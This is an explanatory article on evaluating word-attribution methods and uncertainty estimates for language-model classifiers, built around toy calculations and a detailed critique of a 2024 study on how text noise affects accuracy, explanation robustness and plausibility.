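# Comparing explanation methods and uncertainty estimates across language models

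## What is compared, and why there is no answer key

Researchers use explanation methods to score how much each input word contributed to a language model's output, and uncertainty estimates to score how much a user should doubt that output. Many of the methods in use date from the 2010s and were first tried on images or simple curves. Both kinds of score now have many competing versions, and researchers run large comparisons to learn which ones deserve trust.

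Many of these comparisons use pre-trained language models, networks that developers first train to predict text and then often fine-tune (train further) for a single task. A common task is sentiment classification, in which the model might receive the sentence "A superb, moving film" and return probabilities of 0.95 for positive and 0.05 for negative. An explanation should show which words produced the 0.95, and an uncertainty score should show whether to rely on it.

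### Scoring the words

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines an attribution, also known as a saliency map. The network is a function $F$ that turns an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ into a score between 0 and 1. An attribution is a list of numbers $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$, relative to a baseline $x'$. The baseline is an input that stands for the absence of content, such as a black picture for an image model or word vectors of all zeros for a text model.

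The simplest attribution is the input gradient:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) derives the gradient method by approximating the network near one image with a linear function. The weights of that function are the gradients, and a large weight means that a tiny change in that part of the input would move the score a lot. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector of hundreds of numbers, so researchers have to reduce hundreds of gradient values per word to one. Simonyan and colleagues had the same problem with colour channels and kept the largest magnitude.

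The methods are easy to compare on a toy network that takes one number per word. Suppose "superb" carries $x_1 = 1.5$ units of praise and "moving" carries $x_2 = 0.5$, and the score is the total praise, capped at 1. One such network is $F = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, a two-word version of an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, where ReLU passes on positive numbers and outputs zero otherwise. The total praise is 2, well above the cap, so a tiny change in either number doesn't affect the score. Both gradients are therefore zero, even though removing both words would lower the score from 1 to 0.

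Input times gradient multiplies each gradient by its input value, $a_i = x_i \cdot \partial F(x)/\partial x_i$. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model. In the toy network it is again zero, because the gradient is zero.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with the flat region by collecting gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

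$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

(Here $\alpha$ marks a position on the line; in noise experiments it means the share of words altered.) In the toy network, the score climbs over the first half of the line and is flat over the second, so the average gradient is one half. That gives 0.75 to "superb" and 0.25 to "moving". These add up to 1, the full difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for almost any network. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

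SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) noticed in *SmoothGrad* that gradients can differ sharply between two images that look identical to a person, and they reasoned that a local average would mean more than any single value. They saw little change beyond 50 samples. For text, the noise is added to the word vectors, since it cannot be added to letters. The size of the noise matters a lot. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the toy network stays past its cap and the average gradient is practically zero. With $\sigma = 1$, the noise drops the total below the cap about a quarter of the time, and each word gets 0.24.

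Backpropagation computes gradients by passing a signal backwards from the output, and at each ReLU it blocks the signal if the unit was off. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) propose Guided Backpropagation, which also blocks the signal wherever it is negative. This removes evidence against the class and gives cleaner pictures, but, as they point out, the result is no longer a true gradient.

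The table gives the scores for the running sentence and for a milder one, "A good, touching film". In the milder sentence, "good" carries 0.6 units of praise and "touching" carries 0.2, so the praise stays under the cap.

| Method | "superb", "moving" | "good", "touching" |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Input times gradient | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.6, 0.2 |
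| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.24, 0.24 | 0.56, 0.56 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The zeros for Guided Backpropagation depend on how the network is wired. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ gives the same score as the first one for any non-negative amount of praise, but Guided Backpropagation on it returns 1 for every word in the table.

It is hard to say which row is right, even when we can see the whole network. Deleting "superb" lowers the score to 0.5, while deleting "moving" leaves it at 1. By that test "moving" contributed nothing, although Integrated Gradients attributes a quarter of the result to it. A person asked to underline the words that make the review positive would surely underline both. Researchers therefore distinguish between plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with the words people marked as important,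 and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model's output depended on. In *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that a convincing explanation can miss what happened inside the model. They expect this problem to be worse in large transformers than in simpler networks.

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of mixed up the effects of unnatural inputs, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. They set down properties that any attribution ought to have. One is that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the predictions differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails this requirement. Another is that two networks with identical outputs must get identical attributions. These axioms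 rule out some methods but still allow more than one. For example, when the score is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero and the inputs are 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while a method based on Shapley values (which average over every order of adding the features) splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Integrated Gradients was also claimed to be the only method that meets the original axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes published counterexamples to this claim and repairs it with other sets of axioms, which a critic could reject.

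### Scoring the doubt

Predictive uncertainty is the spread of the model's output probabilities, and the usual measure is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

For "A superb, moving film", with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.29 bits. If the model returns 0.5 and 0.5 when both adjectives are removed, leaving "A film", the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two labels. This calculation is simple only because the labels are fixed. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a model that writes its answers needs other scores, because it produces a new set of probabilities at every step and the range of possible answers is practically unlimited.

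High entropy can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the task itself, as when a phrase is ambiguous or several answers are equally good, and more training does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. Kang and colleagues give the example of a model trained mostly on English that is used on a language with few written resources.

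One set of output probabilities cannot separate the two, and it can also overstate certainty. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) show how a classifier can assign a probability of 1 to an input far from anything in its training data. Their remedy is Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random units of a network during training to prevent overfitting, and normally all units are back on when the model is in use. Gal and Ghahramani leave dropout on, pass the same input through the network many times, and average the results. Each pass uses a slightly different network, so the results can differ.

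That disagreement is what makes it possible to split the entropy. With $T$ runs, where $p_t$ is the output of run $t$ and $\bar p$ is the average output,

$$H[\bar p] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H[p_t] + \text{disagreement}$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the single runs is the aleatoric part, because it would remain even if we knew which network was right. The disagreement, called mutual information, is the epistemic part.

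Suppose every run gives the review "A film" a probability of 0.5 for positive and 0.5 for negative. The total entropy is 1 bit, the average entropy of the runs is also 1 bit, and the disagreement is zero. Training could not reduce this uncertainty, because the review expresses no opinion. Now suppose the review reads "A 5up3rb, m0v1ng f1lm", and half the runs return 0.95 for positive while the other half return 0.05. The average probability is again 0.5 and the total entropy is again 1 bit, but each run has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, which leaves 0.71 bits of disagreement. Training on such spellings could remove most of that disagreement. Total entropy alone does not distinguish the two reviews, and published scores do not always separate it from disagreement. *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma, 2024) calls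 its epistemic score "MC Dropout entropy", which by that description is the total entropy, not the disagreement.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats the objection that mutual information is not at its largest under complete ignorance. One way to represent complete ignorance is to spread the runs evenly over every probability from 0 to 1. Mutual information would then be 0.28 bits, compared with 0.71 for the misspelt review. The paper prefers a split based on variance, under which the epistemic share for the misspelt review is 81 per cent instead of 71. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) sets out several other formulas that researchers have proposed for epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) keeps mutual information because it is widely used and works in practice, but grants that the two kinds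 of uncertainty often do not separate cleanly.

The dropout runs that go into the formula may also be unreliable. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) fitted small networks to curves they had generated, leaving a gap in the middle of the training data. Two standard Bayesian models, which work with a whole distribution of possible functions, became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, as they should. The dropout networks were about equally certain everywhere, whether they had 15 training points or 150. Pooling dropout networks from different random starts restored the expected pattern, but this required training several networks. One-dimensional curves are very different from film reviews, and Djupskås and colleagues want more experiments before anyone discards the method, but their result gives reason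 not to treat dropout disagreement as a direct measure of what a model has not learned.

### The comparison as a grid

A large comparison combines models, datasets, methods, noise settings and measures. Noise here means deliberate damage to the text, such as misspellings or blanked-out words, used to test how the scores change as the input gets worse. The 2024 study by Marjanović and colleagues has five models, three datasets, four attribution methods and seven kinds of noise, with eight noise levels above zero and three rules for choosing which words to damage first. Testing every combination would require 10,080 settings, not counting the choice of measure.

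Each cell of the grid holds a number, such as the plausibility of Integrated Gradients for one model on film reviews with 5 per cent of the words misspelt. The number can't establish that an explanation was right, because the datasets don't record what the model's output depended on. Smilkov and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was "no ground truth" for their maps, and resorted to judging them by eye. A ranking of methods therefore depends on the choice of measure. In the toy network, scoring against underlined words favours an explanation that credits both adjectives, whereas deleting one word at a time favours one that gives all the credit to "superb".

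Uncertainty scores are a little easier to check, since a labelled dataset records whether "positive" was the correct answer. But checking whether 0.95 was the correct probability would require the true chance of each label for that exact sentence, which Kang and colleagues note is unknown in practice. Film reviews have no known odds, but questions can be designed around them, as with the roll of a fair die, and *ProbabilityBench* (2026) is a benchmark with exact ground-truth uncertainty.

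Researchers use different substitutes for an answer key. Some compare an explanation with the words that people marked as important. Others change the input, for instance by deleting the top-scoring words, and measure how much the output changes. Still others construct cases where the answer is known beforehand, such as a model whose output depends on a planted word, and check whether the explanation identifies that word. For uncertainty scores, the usual test is how well they predict errors, often measured by AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a random wrong one.

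## A worked case: five models under seven kinds of noise

Users can't easily tell whether a particular explanation of a model's answer is any good. Marjanović and colleagues asked whether high uncertainty could warn of a bad one, and whether an explanation that changes after slight damage to the text indicates a problem in the model. They fine-tuned five models in the usual way, added noise only to the test texts, and recorded how accuracy, uncertainty and explanations changed. They say most earlier studies of noisy text covered few models and small amounts of noise, and did not look at explanations.

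The study appeared in August 2024, and its models date from 2018 to 2022. The largest has 350 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training), which is very small by today's standards. Marjanović and colleagues wanted to include models with more than a billion parameters, but gradient-based explanations for them would have required too much computation.

### Models, texts and explanation methods

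The researchers picked the models because they were popular and had been pre-trained in different ways. BERT and RoBERTa learned by filling in masked words, ELECTRA by spotting words that another network had swapped in, and GPT-2 and OPT by predicting the next word. The table lists each model's size and its accuracy on clean text after fine-tuning.

| Model | Parameters | SST-2 | SemEval | HateXplain |
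|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 110 million | 92.3% | 92% | 68% |
| RoBERTa base | 125 million | 94.5% | 94% | 69% |
| ELECTRA | 110 million | 96.0% | 91% | 70% |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 92% | 91% | 66% |
| OPT-350M | 350 million | 91% | 91% | 69% |

SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, SemEval 2013 contains tweets with sentiment labels, and HateXplain contains social media posts with labels for hate speech. All three are public and in English, and at least two people marked the important words in every test text. The researchers needed those marks to score plausibility, which ruled out many other datasets. They dropped neutral texts from SemEval and HateXplain because it is doubtful that any marked words can explain a neutral label.

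The SemEval test set has 1,659 marked texts and HateXplain's has 1,142, but SST-2's has only 62. SST-2's marks come from Hummingbird, a separate project that re-annotated parts of several older datasets, and the researchers kept only the sentences from SST-2's validation set so that no test sentence had appeared in training. These 62 sentences supply most of the results in the body of the paper. Each sentence accounts for 1.6 percentage points of accuracy, and a model with a true accuracy of 92 per cent could easily score anywhere between 85 and 99 on them. On SemEval the same model would score between about 91 and 93. A pattern that appears on all three datasets is therefore much better supported than one that appears on SST-2 alone.

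The four explanation methods are Integrated Gradients, input times gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation. The researchers chose gradient-based methods partly because Atanasova and colleagues found in 2020 that such methods did best across many measures, models and tasks. They also wanted any instability in the explanations to come from the network. LIME, a popular alternative, explains a prediction by fitting a simpler model to the network's outputs around one text, so its explanations can also shift because the simpler model fits badly. The researchers left out the plain input gradient because it can be very noisy, and used the four methods as improved versions of it.

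### The noise

Marjanović and colleagues illustrate the noise with a thirteen-word review, "an artful intelligent film that stays within the confines of a well-established genre". At a noise level of 25 per cent, three of the words change.

| Noise | "artful" | "intelligent" | "well-established" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted letter | artfuVl | intDelligent | well-Mestablished |
| Replaced letter | artfjl | intellhgent | Pell-established |
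| Keyboard slip (a neighbouring key) | artdul | intelligegt | well-esfablished |
| L33t speak (digits and symbols for letters) | @r7fu1 | 1n7311193n7 | w311-357@611543d |
| Synonym | disingenous (sic) | sound | good-established |
| Mask token | (mask) | (mask) | (mask) |
| Unknown-word token | (unknown) | (unknown) | (unknown) |

All seven kinds of noise come from earlier work on damaged text or are close variants of those used there. The researchers expect models in use to encounter such noise, since people mistype and leave out words, writers differ in style, and new words keep appearing. The mask token is an exception because readers never see it. It is included because other researchers use it to remove words when they test explanations, and the unknown-word token is included for comparison.

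Replacing a word with a synonym can change the meaning of a sentence. "Disingenuous" is a dictionary synonym of "artful", but in a film review it turns praise into an insult. If a model then switches its answer to negative, it loses a point for what may be a correct reading. The replacement rules also swap one determiner for another at random, replace proper nouns with random names, spell out numerals, and allow a broader or narrower word, such as "berry" for "fruit".

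Synonym noise can't alter every word either. Marjanović and colleagues write that they could alter only about 16.2 per cent of the words in the film reviews and 18.4 per cent of those in the tweets, which would make synonym noise at 25 per cent and above impossible. But they describe these as mostly rare words, slang and unreadable hashtags, which sound more like the words they could *not* alter. If so, they could alter more than 80 per cent of the words, and only the two highest noise levels would be impossible. Either way, synonym noise changes fewer words than masking does at the highest noise levels, which partly explains why it seems milder there.

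The noise level $\alpha$ takes eight values above zero: 5, 10, 25, 50, 70, 80, 90 and 95 per cent. The range is wide because earlier studies had mostly stayed at the low end. At each level the researchers chose which words to change using three different orders. In the random order, a word that changes at 10 per cent stays changed at every higher level. The human order begins with the words that people marked and ranks the rest by part of speech. The gradient order differs from model to model. It relies on HotFlip (Ebrahimi et al., 2018), which uses gradients to estimate how much a swap would change the output. The researchers compared the human and gradient orders to check whether the marked words affect the models' outputs at all.

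The grid's 10,080 settings apply four explanation methods to each of $5 \times 3 \times 7 \times 8 \times 3 = 2{,}520$ noised conditions. There are also 15 clean conditions for reference. Each test text has 168 noised versions for each model. With 2,863 texts, five models and four methods, the full grid would contain about 9.6 million attributions. These would not be independent observations, because many of them share the same texts. For example, a third of the conditions (840) use the same 62 film-review sentences.

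### Accuracy under noise

Every kind of noise lowered accuracy. Across models and datasets, synonyms and keyboard slips typically did the least harm and the mask token did the most. Plausibility followed the same order. The mask token and the unknown-word token had similar effects, as did the three kinds of single-letter error. L33t speak was among the most damaging kinds on SST-2 and very damaging on HateXplain, but its effect was moderate on SemEval. Marjanović and colleagues plot these results as curves and do not tabulate accuracy under noise, so the ranking is more reliable than any estimate of the gaps.

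The order of the words also mattered. Gradient order did more damage than random order at 5 per cent noise, but most of the difference was gone by 10 per cent. Human order did the most damage except at very high noise levels. The models' uncertainty usually rose as accuracy fell, though often by too little.

The researchers suspect that synonyms do little harm because a model represents words of similar meaning by similar vectors, so the later layers receive nearly the same input. This is plausible, but they did not measure the vectors. A simpler reason for the ranking is that the noise types remove different amounts of information. At a given noise level, every type in principle alters the same share of words, but a keyboard slip leaves most of the letters of "artful" in place, l33t speak leaves very few, and a mask leaves none. Masks should therefore do the most damage. The result is still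 useful for estimating how much ordinary typing errors will hurt a classifier, but it doesn't show that models handle typing errors better than masks when both remove the same amount of information.

### Which explanations held steady

Marjanović and colleagues define explanation robustness as the average Pearson correlation between the attribution for the clean text and the attribution for the same text at 5 per cent noise. For two lists of scores $a$ and $a'$ with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar a'$, the correlation is

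$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(a'_i - \bar a')}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a'_i - \bar a')^2}}$$

It is 1 when the two lists rise and fall together exactly, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The lists must have the same length, but models split words into pieces, and a misspelling changes the split. The researchers therefore merged the pieces' scores into one score per word and joined multi-word synonyms with hyphens.

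Suppose the clean scores for "A superb, moving film" are 0, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If noise halves them all, the correlation is still 1, because it depends only on the scores' relative sizes. If noise swaps the scores of the two adjectives, the correlation drops to 0.33.

On all five models, the noise that moved the attributions most tended to be the noise that hurt accuracy most.

| Model | Steadiest method | Noise that moved attributions most |
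|---|---|---|
| BERT | Integrated Gradients | L33t speak |
| RoBERTa | Integrated Gradients | Unknown-word token, l33t speak |
| ELECTRA | Integrated Gradients | Mask token |
| GPT-2 medium | SmoothGrad | Unknown-word token, l33t speak |
| OPT-350M | SmoothGrad, with Guided Backpropagation also high | L33t speak |

Integrated Gradients performed best on the three smallest models, and SmoothGrad performed best on the two larger ones. Guided Backpropagation was usually unstable on every model except OPT. ELECTRA may be sensitive to masks because it was pre-trained on text with replaced words, whereas BERT was pre-trained on text with mask tokens. Robustness was lower overall on HateXplain, the dataset on which the models were least accurate.

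To test whether attributions change because strange-looking words such as "@r7fu1" attract high scores, the researchers correlated the scores with the positions of the altered words. All the correlations were below 0.3 in size, and no combination of model and method gave the altered words higher scores. If anything, SmoothGrad tended to give l33t speak and unknown-word tokens slightly lower scores.

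A high robustness score is not enough to recommend a method. A method that always gave the first word 1 and every other word 0 would be perfectly robust and explain nothing. SmoothGrad on GPT-2 and OPT comes close to this. When the researchers repeated the measurement at 50 per cent noise, robustness fell for most combinations, but it stayed high for SmoothGrad on these two models and for Guided Backpropagation on OPT. Their scores kept much the same pattern even though half the words had changed. SmoothGrad's agreement with the human marks on GPT-2 and OPT was also poor from the start, and it did not get worse as noise increased. Perhaps the scores depended more on a word's position than on the word itself. That would explain both results, but the study doesn't test it.

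Low robustness is also hard to interpret. If noise makes the model rely on different words, a faithful explanation should change too. The definition does not require the model's answer to stay the same, so the average can mix explanations that shifted without reason with explanations that correctly followed a change in the words the model relied on. Marjanović and colleagues nevertheless found a pattern in the shifts. Integrated Gradients held steady under synonyms and keyboard slips and moved more under the noise that did real damage, whereas SmoothGrad showed no such pattern. They conclude that shifting attributions could be a sign of an unstable model when no labels are available, and they recommend Integrated Gradients for smaller models partly for that reason. Their evidence concerns averages over kinds of noise. They suggest the method might also work for a single text, but they do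 not report testing whether texts with unsteady attributions are the ones the model gets wrong.

### Texts too short to change

At 5 per cent noise, many of the texts did not change at all. Marjanović and colleagues explain in an appendix that a short text stays unaltered until the noise level times its length reaches one word:

$$\alpha \times N \geq 1$$

A text needs at least 20 words for 5 per cent noise to alter one of them. The thirteen-word review in the researchers' illustration stays intact at 5 per cent and first changes at 10 per cent. "A superb, moving film" would stay intact until 25 per cent. If fractions round down, a text of 20 to 39 words has exactly one altered word at 5 per cent, the level where the study measures robustness. The researchers mention SST-2 as a dataset with very short texts. Tweets in 2013 were limited to 140 characters, so many of the SemEval texts probably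 fall below 20 words too.

An unaltered text produces the same attribution twice, and the correlation is then 1 whatever the quality of the method. The researchers do not mention leaving such texts out of the average. If they kept them in, the published robustness is too high. With a share $s$ of unaltered texts and a true robustness $r$ on the rest, the reported figure is

$$R = s + (1 - s)\,r$$

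Suppose 60 per cent of the texts are unaltered. A method with a true robustness of 0.75 would then score 0.90, and a method with 0.50 would score 0.80. The gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.10, but the better method stays ahead. Short texts therefore can't explain why Integrated Gradients beat input times gradient on BERT, because both methods were tested on the same texts.

SmoothGrad adds random noise of its own, so two runs on the same text give slightly different scores unless they use the same random numbers. It would therefore gain a little less from unaltered texts than the other methods. This makes its wins on GPT-2 and OPT more convincing, and makes the lead of Integrated Gradients over SmoothGrad on the three smaller models a little less certain.

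Text length affects comparisons between datasets most, since a dataset with longer texts would show lower robustness for that reason alone. The lower figures on HateXplain could reflect the models' weaker performance, as the researchers suggest, or a smaller share of unaltered posts. The patterns were similar when the test was repeated at 50 per cent noise, which is some reassurance because every text of two or more words changes at that level.

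### Guided Backpropagation on models without ReLU

Guided Backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient only in an extra rule that blocks negative signals at ReLU units. The researchers used the version in Captum, a software library of explanation methods. Its code searches the network for ReLU modules and attaches the rule to each one, changing nothing else. If there are none, it returns the ordinary gradient without raising an error, but still prints a notice about setting hooks on ReLU activations.

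Many language models use GELU instead of ReLU. GELU is a smoother function, defined as $\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists a form of GELU as the default for GPT-2, and a model built on GPT-2 medium keeps that setting. Hugging Face's code for BERT also defaults to GELU, and a BERT classifier fine-tuned on SST-2 and a classifier built on ELECTRA both use it. RoBERTa keeps BERT's architecture, so it very likely uses GELU too.

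OPT is the exception. Hugging Face's *opt-350m / config.json*, the settings file for the model in the study, specifies ReLU. According to SemanticDiff's *Use ACT2FN to fetch ReLU activation (#16874)*, a record of a change to the Transformers library, the library's standard ReLU is a module to which other software can attach such rules. The extra rule should therefore take effect on OPT.

The results labeled Guided Backpropagation for BERT, ELECTRA and GPT-2 are therefore results for the plain input gradient, which the researchers had meant to leave out as too noisy. They found it unsteady on those models, which supports their worry about plain gradients but is not evidence about Guided Backpropagation. OPT is the only model on which Guided Backpropagation differed from the plain gradient, and the only one on which the researchers found it surprisingly robust. OPT's ReLU units are an obvious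 possible cause, although it differs from the other models in other ways too.

There is another reason to be careful with the OPT results. Marjanović and colleagues also tabulate how plausibility correlates with uncertainty for each model and method. On OPT, Guided Backpropagation and input times gradient have the same values to three decimals in all twelve comparisons, and so do Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. On the other four models, the same pairs almost always differ. Different methods are unlikely to agree this exactly over hundreds of texts, so the table probably contains a copying or labelling mistake. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients do differ in the robustness results for OPT, so the mistake may be confined to that table. But the only good result for Guided Backpropagation comes from OPT, and someone should rerun it before relying on it.

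## Judging explanations by agreement with people

Marjanović and colleagues judged their explanations by plausibility, meaning how well the scores agreed with the words people had marked. They chose this measure because it suits settings where people and models work together. For example, a content moderator reads an explanation to decide whether to accept a model's answer. A list of words that makes no sense to the moderator is little help, even if it exactly matches how the model computed that answer.

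Human annotators mark the text without seeing any model's output, so one model's odd reaction to blanked-out words can't affect the marks. The same marks can therefore be used to compare BERT, GPT-2 and later models on one scale. The test also takes little compute, because it needs no further runs of the model once the attributions exist.

### Counting the agreement

An attribution gives graded scores, while a mark is either there or not. Average precision deals with this by using only the order of the scores. Sort the words from highest score to lowest and go down the list. At each marked word, note what share of the words so far are marked, then average those shares:

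$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{j}{r_j}$$

Here $M$ is the number of marked words and $r_j$ is the rank of the $j$-th marked word on the list. Suppose people marked "superb" and "moving" in "A superb, moving film", and an attribution ranks "superb" first and "moving" fourth. The shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75. Integrated Gradients ranked the two words first and second in the toy network, so its average precision is 1. The plausibility figure in the 2024 study is the mean of the average precision over all texts.

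A score of 0.75 means little without the chance level for the same texts. On this sentence, a random order scores 0.68 on average, and the worst possible order scores 0.42. If the two marked words were in a 20-word review, a random order would average only 0.22.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares two sets of words, the rationale $A$ and the marked words $B$:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

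If the rationale is "superb" and "film", the two sets share one of three distinct words, so the IoU is 0.33. The number of words chosen for the rationale limits the score. The top 20 per cent of a 20-word tweet is four words, so if people marked ten, the IoU can be at most 0.4.

The two kinds of measure can rank the same classifiers in opposite orders. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained hate-speech classifiers to match human marks and scored their explanations in several ways. One classifier, trained on the words that most annotators had marked, scored 0.141 on a measure based on IoU and 0.745 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to average precision. A second version, trained on every word that any annotator had marked, scored 0.495 and 0.239 on the same measures.

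Word-level explanations also differ between raters, whether people or machines, according to *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025). On HateXplain, one of the three datasets in the 2024 study, Muscato and colleagues report an average IoU of only 0.35 between annotators. In one post they print, which attacks liberals and immigrants, the three annotators marked six, eight and five words. A majority vote keeps six words, while pooling all the marks gives nine. An explanation that selects exactly the six majority words therefore has an IoU of 1 against the majority vote but 0.67 against the pooled marks.

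### The 2020 diagnostic study

The use of mean average precision to measure agreement with people goes back to *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020). Two of the researchers, Augenstein and Lioma, later worked on the 2024 study. The 2020 study compared explanation methods on BERT and two older kinds of network, a CNN and an LSTM, and measured five properties, including agreement with people. The researchers called agreement a simple way to approximate an explanation's quality because they assumed that people would find explanations with high agreement easier to understand. They warned that high agreement does not mean the scores explain the model's prediction.

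For each dataset, the table shows the average number of tokens (words or pieces of words), the number that people marked, and the mean average precision of random scores and of the best method on BERT. The best method was input times gradient for all three datasets.

| Dataset | Tokens | Marked | Random scores | Best method on BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 27 | 5 | 0.297 | 0.624 |
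| Movie Reviews | 835 | 56 | 0.079 | 0.193 |
| Tweet Sentiment Extraction | 21 | 10 | 0.573 | 0.774 |

Random scores on tweets agree with people nearly as well as the best method does on e-SNLI, because people marked about half of each tweet. Agreement with people therefore works for comparing methods only within one dataset.

The measure did expose a problem with averaging a token's hundreds of gradient values into one score, which lets positive and negative values cancel. When Atanasova and colleagues did this, input times gradient scored 0.356 on e-SNLI, not far above chance. It scored 0.624 when they used the length of the vector of values instead.

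They also scored untrained networks with random weights, and the results cast some doubt on plausibility as a measure. On e-SNLI, plain gradients scored 0.502 from a trained LSTM and 0.411 from an untrained one, against 0.297 for random scores. On movie reviews, the corresponding scores were 0.108, 0.106 and 0.079. An untrained network has learned no reasons for its answers, so most of the LSTM's agreement above chance came from something other than training. BERT did not have this problem, as its untrained version scored below chance on e-SNLI.

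The attributions in these tests explain the correct label, even when the model chose a different one. If a model labels "A superb, moving film" as negative, the test checks which words supported "positive". The score therefore doesn't help a user who wants to know why the model made the mistake.

### Altering the marked words first

On all three datasets in the 2024 study, noise lowered accuracy and plausibility more when it was added to the human-marked words first than when it was added in random or gradient order, except at very high noise levels. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that the marks faithfully indicate what is important, and that this justifies using plausibility as a measure of quality.

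The result does show that the classifiers relied on many of the words people marked. If they had relied entirely on other words, the human order would have done no more damage than the random one. But accuracy here means agreement with a label that people chose, and they marked the words that justify that label. Any accurate model should get worse once noise has blanked out "superb" and "moving", because even a careful human reader can't tell what the reviewer thought without them.

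The gradient order is also easy to beat, because at most noise levels it was hardly better than chance as a guide to what the models depended on. The human order also ranked the unmarked words by part of speech, and in a separate check the researchers found that this ranking did more damage than putting those words in random order. Some of the human order's advantage at higher noise levels therefore comes from a rule about grammar rather than from the marks.

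The experiment's results are averages over a dataset, so the explanation of a particular answer can be wrong even if models generally depend on the marked words.

### Right answers for unmarked reasons

A model can give the correct answer for reasons that no person would mark. Suppose a classifier relies on the word "film" because the positive reviews in its training data mostly say "film" and the negative ones mostly say "movie". For "A superb, moving film", a faithful attribution would rank "film" first, with "superb" and "moving" perhaps second and third. If people marked only the two adjectives, that ranking would have an average precision of 0.58, which is below chance. A false attribution that ranked the two adjectives first would score 1 and hide the reliance on "film", a fault the developer needs to find.

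Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they wouldn't need the explanation. They conclude that tests of faithfulness shouldn't use human judgement or human labels. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may trust the prediction for reasons that played no part in producing it, which they suggest may be the worst case.

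The objection would matter less in practice if plausible explanations were usually faithful. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested this on e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They took the top-scoring 20 per cent of tokens as the rationale and computed its IoU with the human marks. They correlated this IoU with a faithfulness score, which measures how often the rationale preserves the model's output better than random tokens do.

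| Model | Explanation | Items | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | Attention | 462 | 0.016 |
| GPT-2 | Gradient | 493 | −0.018 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Attention | 370 | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Gradient | 487 | 0.019 |
| Mistral-7B | Attention | 351 | 0.016 |
| Mistral-7B | Gradient | 485 | 0.012 |

With about 400 items, the test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 or more. A correlation of 0.14 means that one score accounts for 2 per cent of the variation in the other. The test would probably have detected a strong correlation, but it could have missed a weak one.

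Some of these zeros are less informative than others. In a separate check of different prompts, GPT-2 was right on only 31 to 34 per cent of e-SNLI items, about the same as guessing among three labels, so there is little reason to expect its output to depend on the words that justify the correct label. The IoU is also coarse. When the rationale and the set of marked tokens each contain about five tokens, it can take only about six values, and imprecise scores push a correlation towards zero.

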